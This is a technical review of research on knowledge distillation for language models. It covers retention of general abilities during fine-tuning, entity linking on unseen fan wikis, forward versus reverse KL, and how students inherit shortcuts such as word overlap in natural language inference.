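These results may not carry over to distillation as a remedy for over-specialisation, for two reasons. A student in pretraining starts from random parameters and has no earlier abilities to lose, so an out-of-domain gain is evidence of how it handles unfamiliar text, not of retention. Its transfer set is also broad. Fifty billion tokens of educational web pages touch on law, medicine and mathematics, so the loss compares student and teacher on inputs related to much of the later test material. A student fine-tuned on contracts or medical notes already has general abilities, and its transfer set covers few of them.

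The benefit of a weak or equal teacher also seems to depend on the stage of training. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 939,000 example answers to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions. SFT gave an average score of 51.57 on five tests. Distillation from a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same answers gave 51.52, although the teacher scored 66.41. Replacing it with a 70-billion-parameter model that had received much broader instruction training improved the student's average by about 4%. With only 10,000 examples, distillation from the same-data teacher beat SFT by up to 5 points. Liu and colleagues infer that a teacher helps when it can supply something the student could not easily learn from the training data. They did not measure forgetting, and their training on varied instructions was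 broader than the usual adaptation to one domain.

Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, used a much narrower transfer set. Their task at NVIDIA was to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. The teacher was Qwen3-32B, and the student was the same model with half its parameters removed. This pruning cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 83.6 to 40.3. When they distilled the student only on the teacher's short labels, its general knowledge fell further as they added headlines. Some of the lost knowledge returned when they also distilled it on the teacher's written reasoning about the headlines. This resembles the pruned translation system that recovered its news score by training on theses. In both cases the subject was narrow, but the loss compared teacher and student on full sentences of ordinary language,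 which can transfer more general knowledge than a label of one to three tokens.

Ghita and colleagues also distilled the full-sized model on 200,000 headlines and concluded that this did not materially damage its general knowledge. Its MMLU score stayed close to 82, but on a harder version of the test it scored 57 to 59, compared with 65.5 for the original model. They took the original model's scores from its developer's report, so differences in test setup may explain part of the gap.

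Research on speculative decoding, a way to speed up language models, has compared task text and general text directly. A small model proposes the next few tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them, so the acceptance rate measures how closely the two agree. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) distils small Qwen and Llama models toward larger ones in 13 languages. Distillation on the large model's translations raised acceptance for translation in every language but often lowered it for writing stories in the same language. Distillation on general text in each language helped both tasks in some languages and harmed both in others. For languages with little written material online, "general" text may consist largely of Bible translations or children's stories, which offer little protection on other kinds of text. These results concern agreement between models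 and do not show whether the small models' answers got better or worse.

*Minifinetuning* (2025) needs no general text. It sets the target for each token somewhere between the untuned model's prediction and the correct token, which limits how far training can move the model at any point. However, the model gets no direct training signal about text outside the domain.

General text can supply that signal. Suppose the trainer of the toy model adds examples in which x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The teacher outputs 1 on these examples, so the distillation loss grows as soon as the student's response to x₂ drifts. The student can then learn the new response to x₁ while keeping the old response to x₂.

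Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with real models in *Forgetting in Language Models*. While fine-tuning on the new material, they added a forward KL penalty, computed on general text, between a frozen copy of the model and the student. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips. Plain fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the penalty prevented almost all of that loss.

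Public text from another model's training set worked as the general text, as did text that the Llama model generated from only the marker that opens a document, so the method did not need Llama's original training data, which Meta has not published. The choice of loss mattered more than the source of the text. Ordinary next-token training on the public text made forgetting worse than plain fine-tuning did, perhaps because it made the model learn a new kind of text as well. The KL penalty only required the model's predictions to stay the same.

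This protection depends on the model having spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two models of about six million parameters on a mixture of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. The model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. The one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, whatever the weight on the penalty. This is a concern for the small models that most need protection, because developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than those in commercial use.

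The teacher in these tests was also an earlier version of the student, so the penalty could preserve abilities but not add any. Marek and colleagues did not test a larger teacher. Used on general text, one might do both, as Lu and Liu's pretraining results suggest, or it might pull the student away from its existing abilities while training it towards better ones.

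## Linking names to entities in unfamiliar domains

Few of the fine-tuning experiments so far used a larger teacher and also tested the student on subjects it had never trained on. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) did both in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* They trained language models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on Wikipedia, some with the help of a 26-billion-parameter teacher, then tested them on fan-written encyclopedias about Star Trek, Lego, the Yu-Gi-Oh! card game and the fantasy world Forgotten Realms.

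Entity disambiguation means deciding which entry in a reference work a name refers to. In the sentence "Mercury completes an orbit in 88 days", "Mercury" refers to the planet, not the chemical element or the singer. Each new domain has its own list of entities, and organisations that want to link names to such a list seldom have labelled examples. A system trained on Wikipedia that still worked in other domains would save them the labelling.

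### From a name to an entity

The pipeline has three steps and comes from *LELA* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers. A search program first collects candidates, here 64 entries that match on keywords. A small language model, the reranker, then reads the passage beside one candidate's description at a time and judges whether they match. It scores each candidate as σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no), where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the logits for the answers "yes" and "no", and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The ten highest-scoring candidates go to another model, the selector, which reads them together, reasons in writing and names one. The selector does this ten times, and the pipeline returns the most frequent answer.

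One test passage describes a Lego game in which a villain uses orbs to turn townspeople into "zombies". The reranker narrowly linked "zombies" to the wrong entry, scoring the orb at 0.0468 and the villain's skeleton drones at 0.0464. A distilled selector correctly chose the drones, and its written reasoning identified them as the zombies and the orb as the object that creates them.

Haffoudhi and colleagues compared five ways of training the pipeline on about 50,000 Wikipedia passages, each with one marked name and its correct entity. One method, reranking alone, stops after the second step and takes the highest-scoring candidate. Another, direct selection, uses supervised fine-tuning to train a model to choose among the ten candidates by outputting only the number of the correct one.

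The remaining recipes, RLVR and the two kinds of distillation, train a selector that reasons before it answers. In RLVR, the selector writes 16 answers to each passage, and the correct entities serve as a reward. Distillation uses the correct entities only to decide which examples stay in the training set. Off-policy distillation keeps only the teacher's correct answers.

The main teacher was Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, which stores 26 billion parameters but uses about 3.8 billion per token. The largest Gemma student, E4B, uses about 4.5 billion per token. The teacher's advantage therefore comes from storing more parameters, not from doing more computation per token. It is the more capable model, scoring 82.6 on MMLU Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, against 69.4 for E4B.

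### Scores on the unseen wikis

The four test wikis belong to ZESHEL, a benchmark that *Zero-Shot Entity Linking by Reading Entity Descriptions* (2019) introduced to measure how well entity-linking systems work in new domains. They contain 10,000 marked names. Haffoudhi and colleagues count only the names whose correct entity is among the 64 candidates, about 68% of them, so a score of 84 means the pipeline links roughly 57% of all names correctly.

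The table gives the average score over the four wikis. No model had trained on any of them during fine-tuning.

| Recipe | Qwen3-0.6B | Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector without training | 12.7 | 52.1 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| Reranking alone | 66.0 | – | – | 77.6 |
| Direct selection | 60.8 | – | – | 77.3 |
| RLVR | 48.3 | 69.7 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 63.5 | 69.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
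| Off-policy distillation | 74.6 | 78.2 | 83.7 | 80.9 |

The Gemma students learned from the Gemma teacher, which scores 84.9. The Qwen students learned from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scores 80.9, except for the student that scored 74.6, which learned from the Gemma teacher. That student scored 73.1 with the Qwen teacher. The reranking scores come from specialised Qwen rerankers of the same sizes.

On the unseen wikis, off-policy distillation gave the best result for every student. It brought Gemma-4-E4B within 1.2 points of its teacher, while the best 4B result from any other recipe was 78.7. On tests built from Wikipedia, the five 4B recipes scored almost the same: reranking 81.0, RLVR 80.5, off-policy distillation 80.4, on-policy distillation 80.1 and direct selection 79.5. A developer who looked only at the Wikipedia tests would have chosen the reranker, which scored six points lower than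 off-policy distillation on the unseen wikis.

The effect was largest for the smallest model. Without training, Qwen3-0.6B picked the right entity 12.7% of the time. RLVR raised that to 48.3%, still below direct selection, and training was unstable, probably because the model rarely reached a correct answer and so rarely received a reward. Accuracy with off-policy distillation was 74.6%. Some of the rise may come from the earlier reranking step, because training on Wikipedia also improved the 0.6B reranker, which put the correct entity in its top ten 62% of the time before training and 95% after.

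These results measure accuracy in unseen domains, not retention. Training on Wikipedia without a teacher improved the students' accuracy on the fan wikis, raising Qwen3-4B from 67.8 to 77.3 with direct selection, and the teacher added to that gain. The wikis were new to the fine-tuning, but both model families had already trained on large amounts of text that may well have covered Star Trek and Lego. For Gemma 4, that text included web documents up to January 2025.

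Over-specialisation did appear in two other comparisons. Haffoudhi and colleagues trained the distilled Gemma students further on Wikipedia with RLVR, and scores on the unseen wikis fell from 78.2 to 72.9 for E2B and from 83.7 to 77.2 for E4B. Continued training without the teacher therefore removed most of the larger student's advantage over the other recipes.

The other comparison used biomedical acronyms, where a system must choose the right long form from an average of 278 options without descriptions. Qwen3-4B scored 53.5 with no training, 48.2 after RLVR and 41.5 after direct selection. The distilled Gemma-4-E4B scored 53.4, the best of the trained models but no better than the untrained Qwen. If the two untrained 4B models are about equally good at acronyms, which the researchers did not report, distillation avoided the drop seen with the other training methods. The teacher scored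 65.7. Haffoudhi and colleagues attribute the gap to medical knowledge, which training on Wikipedia name linking does not provide.

### How much of the gain comes from distillation

Besides learning from a teacher, the student in off-policy distillation writes out its reasoning and votes over ten attempts, while the direct selector outputs one number. A model can gain a good deal from reasoning alone. In *LELA*, the untrained reasoning model Magistral Small scored 83.1 on the same wikis, while a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia to choose without reasoning scored 77.1.

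The pattern of errors also suggests that reasoning matters. About 28% of the names in ZESHEL match an entry's title except for a qualifier, as with "Batman" and "Batman (Lego)". On these, the distilled 4B selector beat the reranker by 8.7 points. Its lead was 4.0 points on names that share little wording with the title, and at most 1.2 on the rest. Reading the passage and comparing descriptions should help most when the name alone does not identify the right entry.

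RLVR is a rough control because it trains a selector to reason without a teacher. Off-policy distillation scored 7.4 points higher than RLVR with the same Gemma-4-E4B student, and 2.9 points higher with Qwen3-4B, which had a weaker teacher. Reasoning therefore does not explain the whole gain, and the teacher's text seems to add something. A cleaner control would train the student on its own correct answers, filtered in the same way, to test whether it matters that a stronger model writes the training text.

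It is harder to tell whether the distillation loss contributes anything. Qwen and Gemma divide text into different tokens, so a Qwen student cannot match a Gemma teacher's probabilities position by position. Haffoudhi and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy distillation in that case is plain SFT on the teacher's answers. The 0.6B result of 74.6 is therefore evidence for training on a larger model's writing, as in sequence-level distillation for translation, and not for a penalty on differences in probability. The Gemma students' loss is only partly closer to the usual one, because the training software kept one token from the vocabulary at each position and lumped all the others together. In the first section's example, where the teacher's probabilities were (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), this loss would convey that the teacher gives class 1 a probability of 0.70, but not that it gives class 2 a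 higher probability than class 3.

Every score in the table also comes from a single training run. The margins of error that Haffoudhi and colleagues report, about one point either way at 4B, reflect the choice of test names and not the variation between runs. They reply that they rely on rankings that recur across model sizes, families and test domains. Off-policy distillation's lead does recur, including on the biomedical acronyms, but its margin over on-policy distillation is much less stable, at 5.8 points for Gemma-4-E4B, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Qwen3-1.7B. A one-point difference could easily disappear in a second run.

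### Who writes the text, and which way the KL runs

Haffoudhi and colleagues followed the usual practice of using forward KL for off-policy distillation and reverse KL for on-policy distillation, so either the KL direction or the sampling policy could explain the gap between the two recipes. They therefore trained Gemma-4-E4B with all four combinations and tested each on the unseen wikis.

| Who wrote the training text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
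|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.69 | 82.68 |
| Student | 83.76 | 77.85 |

With forward KL, the student did equally well on its own text and on the teacher's, so the teacher having written the text can't explain why the off-policy recipe won. Reverse KL lost only one point on teacher-written text, but almost six on student-written text.

Piskorz and colleagues ran the same kind of test, with three runs per setting and the teacher's full probabilities, and also found forward KL safer. With forward KL, their one-billion-parameter students averaged 71% to 73% on three reasoning tasks, whoever wrote the text and at both learning rates. With reverse KL, the averages ranged from 35% to 72%.

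Forward and reverse KL correct a student's errors with very different gradients. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.0001. If all other tokens are counted as one alternative, forward KL pushes the token's logit down with a gradient of 0.2, and reverse KL with a gradient of 1.25. If the teacher's probability is one in a million, the forward gradient is still 0.2, but the reverse gradient is 1.99. The reverse gradient grows without limit as the teacher's probability approaches zero, so a few tokens to which the teacher gives very low probability can dominate an update. If instead the teacher gives a token 0.5 and the student gives it 0.001, forward KL pushes the logit up with a gradient of 0.499, and reverse KL with only 0.007. Reverse KL therefore does little to teach a student words it does not already use.

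This weakness should matter most when the student writes the text, because that text rarely contains those words either. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the teacher has a record of past attempts at a task in its prompt and the student does not. On two tasks, training on teacher-written text with forward KL transferred 96.7% and 98.4% of the benefit of that record, while training on student-written text with reverse KL transferred 9.1% and 0.4%.

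The one-token shortcut may also have contributed to the poor result of 77.85. For forward KL the software kept the teacher's most probable token, and for reverse KL it kept whichever token was in the text. In three of the four combinations, the loss therefore included a token that the teacher had generated or rated most probable. In the combination that failed, the student learned only whether its own token was likely under the teacher, not which token the teacher would have written. The size of the correction also depended on which token the student happened to write. In the example from the first section, the full reverse KL is 0.164, but the one-token version is 0.087, 0.006 or 0.140, depending on the class.

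Haffoudhi and colleagues found the same recipe unstable with the smaller E2B student, whose answers grew to about 3,000 tokens while its accuracy fell. A preliminary rerun with the full vocabulary was more stable. Piskorz and colleagues found that reverse KL remained fragile with both the partial and full vocabularies, so the partial vocabulary is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Evidence from mathematics complicates the case for forward KL. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6B Qwen model on mathematics problems with 4B and 8B teachers, again in all four combinations and with full probabilities. Reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher than forward KL on average. Training on student-written text scored 1.80 points higher than training on teacher-written text, and 3.55 points higher when the answers were long. Their learning rate was one-twentieth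 of the lower rate used by Piskorz and colleagues, which may have kept reverse KL from making the large, erratic updates described above.

Training on long answers with reverse KL raised the student's scores, but the student then put nearly all its probability on one continuation at each step, and its answers often ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens. When Zhao and colleagues continued training with RLVR, a student distilled with reverse KL on its own text fell from about 45% to 36% on one mathematics test, while its forward-KL counterpart rose from about 40% to 45%. A student that produces a narrower range of answers leaves fewer alternatives for RLVR to reinforce.

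These tests mostly measure accuracy on the kind of task the student trained on. Piskorz and colleagues found that student-written text did help on harder problems. They trained students on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Students trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on the teacher's text, with either KL direction. No such benefit appeared on the fan wikis, where the task stays equally hard and only the subject changes. On current evidence, forward KL is the better default for a student facing a new subject, and who writes the text matters little once the KL direction is forward. Teacher-written text then takes less compute, since the trainer can reuse it.

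### The teacher as a ceiling

Haffoudhi and colleagues also tested the case where a developer has a few labelled examples from the new domain. They took 100 names from each fan wiki, held 10 back for validation, and trained a separate copy of each model for each wiki. For the selectors that reason, this training started from the student already distilled on Wikipedia.

RLVR, which had done no better than reranking on the unseen wikis, now did best. It raised Gemma-4-E4B from about 83.7 to 85.9, one point above the teacher. Continued off-policy distillation reached 84.9 and on-policy distillation 84.2, both close to the teacher's score. RLVR's one-point lead is within the margin of error and comes from one run per wiki, but RLVR also scored highest at the two smaller model sizes.

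The researchers attribute the difference to the teacher limiting how far a distilled student can improve. The student imitates a teacher that has never trained on Lego or Star Trek names, and once the student matches it, the loss has no error left to correct. RLVR compares the student's answers with the correct entities, which contain information the teacher lacks.

Haffoudhi and colleagues also tried a better teacher in this setting, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, which scores 87.9. The students did worse than with the smaller teacher, reaching 83.0 off-policy and 82.7 on-policy, so the teacher's score is not the only limit. The student's capacity cannot be the obstacle either, since RLVR took the same student to 85.9 with the same examples. With only 90 training passages per wiki, the better teacher may have had too little text to pass on its advantage.

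The 31B model may also be harder for this student to imitate. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective, and attributes this to the distance between its probabilities and the student's. The student here had also been trained earlier to imitate the 26B model, so switching teachers meant undoing some of that training.

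Other research shows that whether a student can outperform its teacher depends on the training method. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), students that learned multi-step computer tasks by on-policy distillation overtook their teachers partway through training and then fell back. The paper attributes this to the distillation loss, which corrects the student's weak decisions but also, more slowly at first, weakens good decisions that the teacher would not have made. Students finished up to 20 points above their teachers when training switched off the teacher's correction wherever it conflicted with a student's successful choice and kept the probability of such choices from falling too low.

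*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) gives a similar result for mathematics. An 8B student trained with a modified form of on-policy distillation averaged 76.1%, against 73.8% for its 30B teacher. With the standard form, the student scored below the teacher.

A student's existing abilities can also limit what it gains from training. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) compares how often small students solve a problem in one attempt with how often they solve it in at least one of many. On-policy distillation raised the one-attempt rate but hardly changed the other, so most of the gain came from problems the student could already solve occasionally. On the fan wikis, Haffoudhi and colleagues found this limit with RLVR instead. Distillation increased the share of names the student got right at least once in ten attempts, while RLVR mainly made it more consistent on names it could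 already get right.

### What adaptation cost on the original domain

After training the 4B models on each fan wiki, Haffoudhi and colleagues retested them on AIDA, a set of news articles with names linked to Wikipedia. This measures retention, because the models had first learned to link names to Wikipedia. In the table, the gains are averages over the four wikis, and the losses are the smallest and largest of the four.

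| Recipe for adaptation | Gain on the new wikis | Loss on AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 2.2 | 2.0 to 5.8 |
| Off-policy distillation | 1.2 | 0.0 to 1.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Reranking alone | 6.1 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Direct selection | 4.5 | 0.7 to 2.6 |

RLVR lost the most on AIDA. Its largest loss there, 5.8 points, came after training on the Yu-Gi-Oh! wiki, the domain where it also gained the most. In mathematics, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found that RLVR preserved other abilities well. The version used here had no penalty for moving away from the starting model and trained repeatedly on just 90 passages, either of which could have encouraged the student to specialise.

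Haffoudhi and colleagues recommend distillation when one model has to serve several domains. Their results support distillation over RLVR, but they are weak evidence that the teacher protected the student. The distilled students already resembled their teacher before adaptation, so the distillation loss had little left to change, and they gained little on the new wikis. The reranker, which had no teacher, gained 6.1 points on the wikis and lost at most 1.5 on AIDA. It had more to gain because it started from a lower score on the wikis, but its result shows that a model can adapt to a new domain and keep most of its accuracy on the old one without distillation.

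AIDA also tests only the skill that the models had just learned, on another kind of text. Haffoudhi and colleagues did not measure whether the models kept general abilities from pretraining, such as answering questions or following instructions, so a student could have kept its score on AIDA while getting much worse at other tasks.

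## Language inference and question answering: students that learn shortcuts

The students had learned things from Wikipedia that were incomplete but basically right for the fan wikis. Training data can also contain shortcuts, and a student that learns one scores well until the text changes. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis).

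### Word overlap and the HANS test

The usual training set is MNLI, about 393,000 sentence pairs from several genres, labelled as entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction or neutral. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and one of the other two labels in 261. A model that ignored word order and answered "entailment" whenever it found complete overlap would be right on 89% of these pairs. The exceptions do little to discourage this rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, and a model can handle those with a second shortcut based on the word "not".

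McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the hypothesis follows only half the time. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". In other pairs the hypothesis copies neighbouring words ("The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced") or a whole clause ("If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not imply "The actor slept"). A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so a score of 52% is barely better than giving the same answer every time.

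Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best language models, were almost always right on HANS when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but mostly scored below 10% when it did not. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. More recent work has found much the same. The fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the HANS pairs whose hypothesis reorders the premise's words but does not follow from it. The 9.5% score varied by almost ten points between training runs, and the overall HANS score by more than one and a half, so a gain of a point or two on HANS is weak evidence of improvement.

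### Distilling on the original training text

*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) was among the first studies to test whether compressed language models rely on shortcuts more than their teachers do. The teacher was BERT, with 109 million parameters, and the students had 66 million. Two of the students, DistilBERT and MiniLM, had already been distilled from BERT on general text by their developers. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI, averaged over three runs. "Labels only" means the fine-tuning itself used no teacher.

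| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, the teacher | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| DistilBERT, labels only | 82.3 | 51.2 |
| MiniLM, labels only | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| First six layers of BERT, labels only | 80.8 | 51.6 |
| Six-layer model pretrained without a teacher, labels only | 81.6 | 52.2 |
| MiniLM, with BERT as teacher | 83.1 | 53.7 |
| MiniLM, with softened BERT predictions | 83.7 | 57.8 |

Earlier distillation on general text helped the students on MNLI but not on HANS, where models of the same size trained without a teacher scored slightly higher. Adding a teacher during fine-tuning, with λ at 0.9, raised MiniLM's HANS score by 2.3 points. On a fact-checking task, the same change added 3.1 and 0.3 points on two tests that neutralise misleading cue words. Du and colleagues attribute the small gains to the teacher's own lack of robustness. BERT's HANS score of 59.8 is less than ten points above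 the score for always answering "entailment".

Their own method softens the teacher's predictions on examples that look easy, on the theory that a model can solve these by shortcut. To find them, they removed parameters from BERT at five levels of severity and measured how much the loss on each training example varied. An example whose loss hardly changed counted as easy. They then raised the teacher's probabilities on each example to a power between 0.5 (easiest) and 1 (hardest) and rescaled them to add up to 1. A power of 0.5 is the same as a temperature of 2. This brought MiniLM to 57.8 on HANS, close to its teacher, while softening every example equally gave only 53.8.

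Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) compare students with and without a teacher more thoroughly in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* They trained BERT and T5 models of five sizes on MNLI and on a set of question pairs in which word overlap also misleads. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they used several methods meant to suppress shortcuts. Students with a teacher did better than students without one on familiar text, but on the shortcut tests the average difference stayed within one point either way. A larger teacher did not reliably help. For the smallest student under ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one raised their measure of shortcut reliance from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

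Cheng and colleagues also tried three ways to improve the transfer, and changing the training data worked best. Without these changes, the student relied on shortcuts more than its teacher did, by 12.7 points. The gap fell to 8.2 points when both models trained on data that earlier researchers had filtered to weaken the shortcuts, or on images balanced for the same purpose. Distilling in stages through models of intermediate size reduced it to 9.9, and starting the student from the teacher's parameters reduced it to 11.5.

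### Why the training text hides the problem

The mechanism is the same as in the toy model, where the loss gave no information about an input that was always 0 in training. Suppose one teacher uses the grammar of a sentence pair and another uses only word overlap. On an MNLI pair with complete overlap and the label "entailment", both might give entailment a probability of 0.97. The distillation loss and the student's update are then the same for both teachers. Only pairs on which the two teachers disagree can make their students differ, and MNLI has 261 candidates among its 393,000 examples.

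If the teacher follows the shortcut, it can do harm on those few pairs too. Suppose the correct label is neutral but the teacher gives entailment a probability of 0.9. With λ at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the blended target for entailment is 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. Training on labels alone would push the student's probability for entailment toward 0, so the teacher cancels most of the correction the label would have provided.

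So distillation can protect a student from a shortcut only if the teacher resists the shortcut and the training text includes cases where the cue fails. A teacher that uses the shortcut passes it on, and a loss computed only on text where the cue works cannot correct it. (The same happens in image classification, where simple distillation fell to nearly random accuracy in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026).)

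Stacey and Rei (2023) come close to separating the two conditions in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*. Their teacher, RoBERTa-large, has 355 million parameters and scored 76.6 on HANS, so it resisted the shortcut much better than BERT. Their student, DistilRoBERTa, has 83 million parameters and scored 59.9 without a teacher. Distilling on MNLI raised the student's score to only 61.8, closing less than 2 points of a gap of almost 17.

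The researchers then used GPT-3 to write 4,695 pairs with high word overlap. It wrote a sentence containing a given conjunction, then wrote a second from the same words, shuffled and with the conjunction removed. It also filtered out pairs that were incoherent or whose sentences meant the same thing. The pairs had no labels, so the student learned only the teacher's probabilities on them. Adding these pairs to the distillation raised the HANS score to 65.1 and left MNLI accuracy at 84.3. Distilling on them alone gave 68.3 on HANS but lowered MNLI to 81.6. These runs averaged several teachers, which added about half a point in the researchers' other experiments, so most of the gain probably came from the generated pairs.

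Existing training text can serve the same purpose if the trainer finds the right examples in it. During distillation, Stacey and Rei repeated six times the examples that the student had answered wrongly, and the HANS score reached 65.9 with no new text. Selecting by the student's mistakes worked better than selecting by the teacher's, scoring 65.9 against 60.9 on a version of another inference test that leaves out questions with giveaway wording.

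### Generated text for unseen genres

In that study, Stacey and Rei mainly examined a change of domain. They trained the students on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on photo captions, and tested them on the ten genres of MNLI. They had GPT-3 write sentences in four of those genres, including government documents and travel guides, from only a short description of each. GPT-3 also wrote a hypothesis for every sentence, giving 47,955 pairs. The student again learned the teacher's probabilities on these pairs. The table shows results for a student with 4.4 million parameters and a BERT teacher with 110 million. Results for the distilled students are averages over ten runs.

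| Model | Photo captions | Genres matched to the generated text | Other genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, labels only | 78.3 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| Student, generated text with GPT-3's intended labels | 78.2 | 45.6 | 46.5 |
| Student, standard distillation | 80.3 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| Student, distillation with generated text | 80.5 | 57.2 | 59.9 |
| BERT, the teacher | 90.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The middle column covers five genres, four of which GPT-3 imitated. The generated text helped about as much as the teacher did on its own, even in genres GPT-3 had not been asked to imitate. This benefit depended on the teacher's predictions. GPT-3 often wrote a hypothesis that didn't match the requested label, and training on the requested labels lowered the student's score by nine points. The same pairs helped when the student trained on the teacher's predictions instead.

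The gains are still small next to the 18 points that separate student and teacher, and a stronger teacher did not close the gap. DeBERTa, with 184 million parameters, scored 84.6 on the matched genres, almost ten points above BERT, but its very small student reached only 57.5. When BERT was the student, distillation from DeBERTa with generated text raised its score from 75.0 to 77.4, and 0.6 points of that gain came from standard distillation. The very small student may lack the capacity to learn more.

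Generated text can also contain the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and had it write 1.8 million similar pairs. Pairs with complete word overlap were more common than in MNLI, but only slightly more of them were entailments (92%, against 90% in MNLI). Further training on this text did not consistently make another copy of the model worse on HANS. When they selected the generated pairs so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy fell toward zero on the HANS pairs where overlap does not mean entailment.

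### Weighting examples by the teacher's stability

The generated text so far imitated a known domain or broke a known cue. Kannangara and Dutta, writing in September 2026, add a way to judge which of the teacher's predictions deserve trust. They tested it on language inference, question answering, the marking of names in text, and sentiment classification. In one family of models, a very small DeBERTa student learned from a larger DeBERTa teacher, which the main text describes as the "base" size and the appendix as the smaller "small" size. In the other, Qwen2.5-0.5B learned from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method, invariance-weighted distillation, has four steps:

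1. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites each training example up to five times, changing its surface but keeping the correct answer. For language inference, the rewrites raise or lower word overlap, add a negation or an irrelevant detail, change the length, or restructure the sentence. The trainer throws out rewrites that would change the answer.
2. The teacher answers every version of the example, and the trainer computes D, the average disagreement over all pairs of versions. For question answering, the disagreement between two answers is 1 minus their F1 score, which measures how many words they share. For classification it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.
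3. The example receives a weight w = exp(−D/τ), where τ sets how sharply the weight falls as disagreement grows. The main experiments mostly used τ = 1. The trainer then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each batch.
4. The student trains on all versions with the combined loss. The weight multiplies only the KL term, so on an unstable example the student relies more on the label.

Suppose the teacher answers three versions of a question with "Marie Curie", "Marie Curie" and "Curie". The short answer has an F1 of 0.67 against the full one, so the three pairwise disagreements are 0, 0.33 and 0.33. Their mean, D, is 0.22, which gives a weight of 0.80. On another question the teacher gives three answers with no word in common, so D is 1 and the weight is 0.37. If a batch held only these two questions, the rescaled weights would be 1.37 and 0.63.

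At τ = 1 the method therefore reweights examples only mildly. A question on which the teacher's answers contradict each other completely still keeps more than a third of the weight of a perfectly stable one, and for classification the lowest possible weight is a half. In practice the weights were more even than that. Kannangara and Dutta report an effective sample size of 95% to 99% of the number of examples on every task, where 100% would mean equal weights.

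### What the theorem assumes

Kannangara and Dutta also prove that the weighting can make the student's updates depend less on how the teacher's probabilities vary between versions of an example. They split the teacher's probabilities on each version into the average over all versions, π, and that version's deviation from the average, s. The gradient of forward KL is linear in the teacher's probabilities, so it splits exactly into a part from π, which they call causal, and a part from s, which they call spurious. They compare weightings by the average squared size of the spurious part divided by that of the causal part. For a large training set, invariance weighting never gives a higher ratio than equal weighting, and it gives a lower one unless the teacher varies equally on every example.

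The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The deviations average to zero over the versions of an example and are independent between examples.
- How much the teacher varies on an example is unrelated to how far the student is from π on that example.
- The student's parameters respond equally to a push in any direction of its output.

Suppose these assumptions hold, the teacher's average squared deviation is 0.1 on one example and 0.5 on another, and the student's squared distance from π is 0.2 on both. Equal weights give a ratio of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. Weights of exp(−0.1) and exp(−0.5) reduce the average squared deviation to 0.26 and the ratio to 1.30. The denominator stays at 0.2 because the second assumption makes it independent of the weights.

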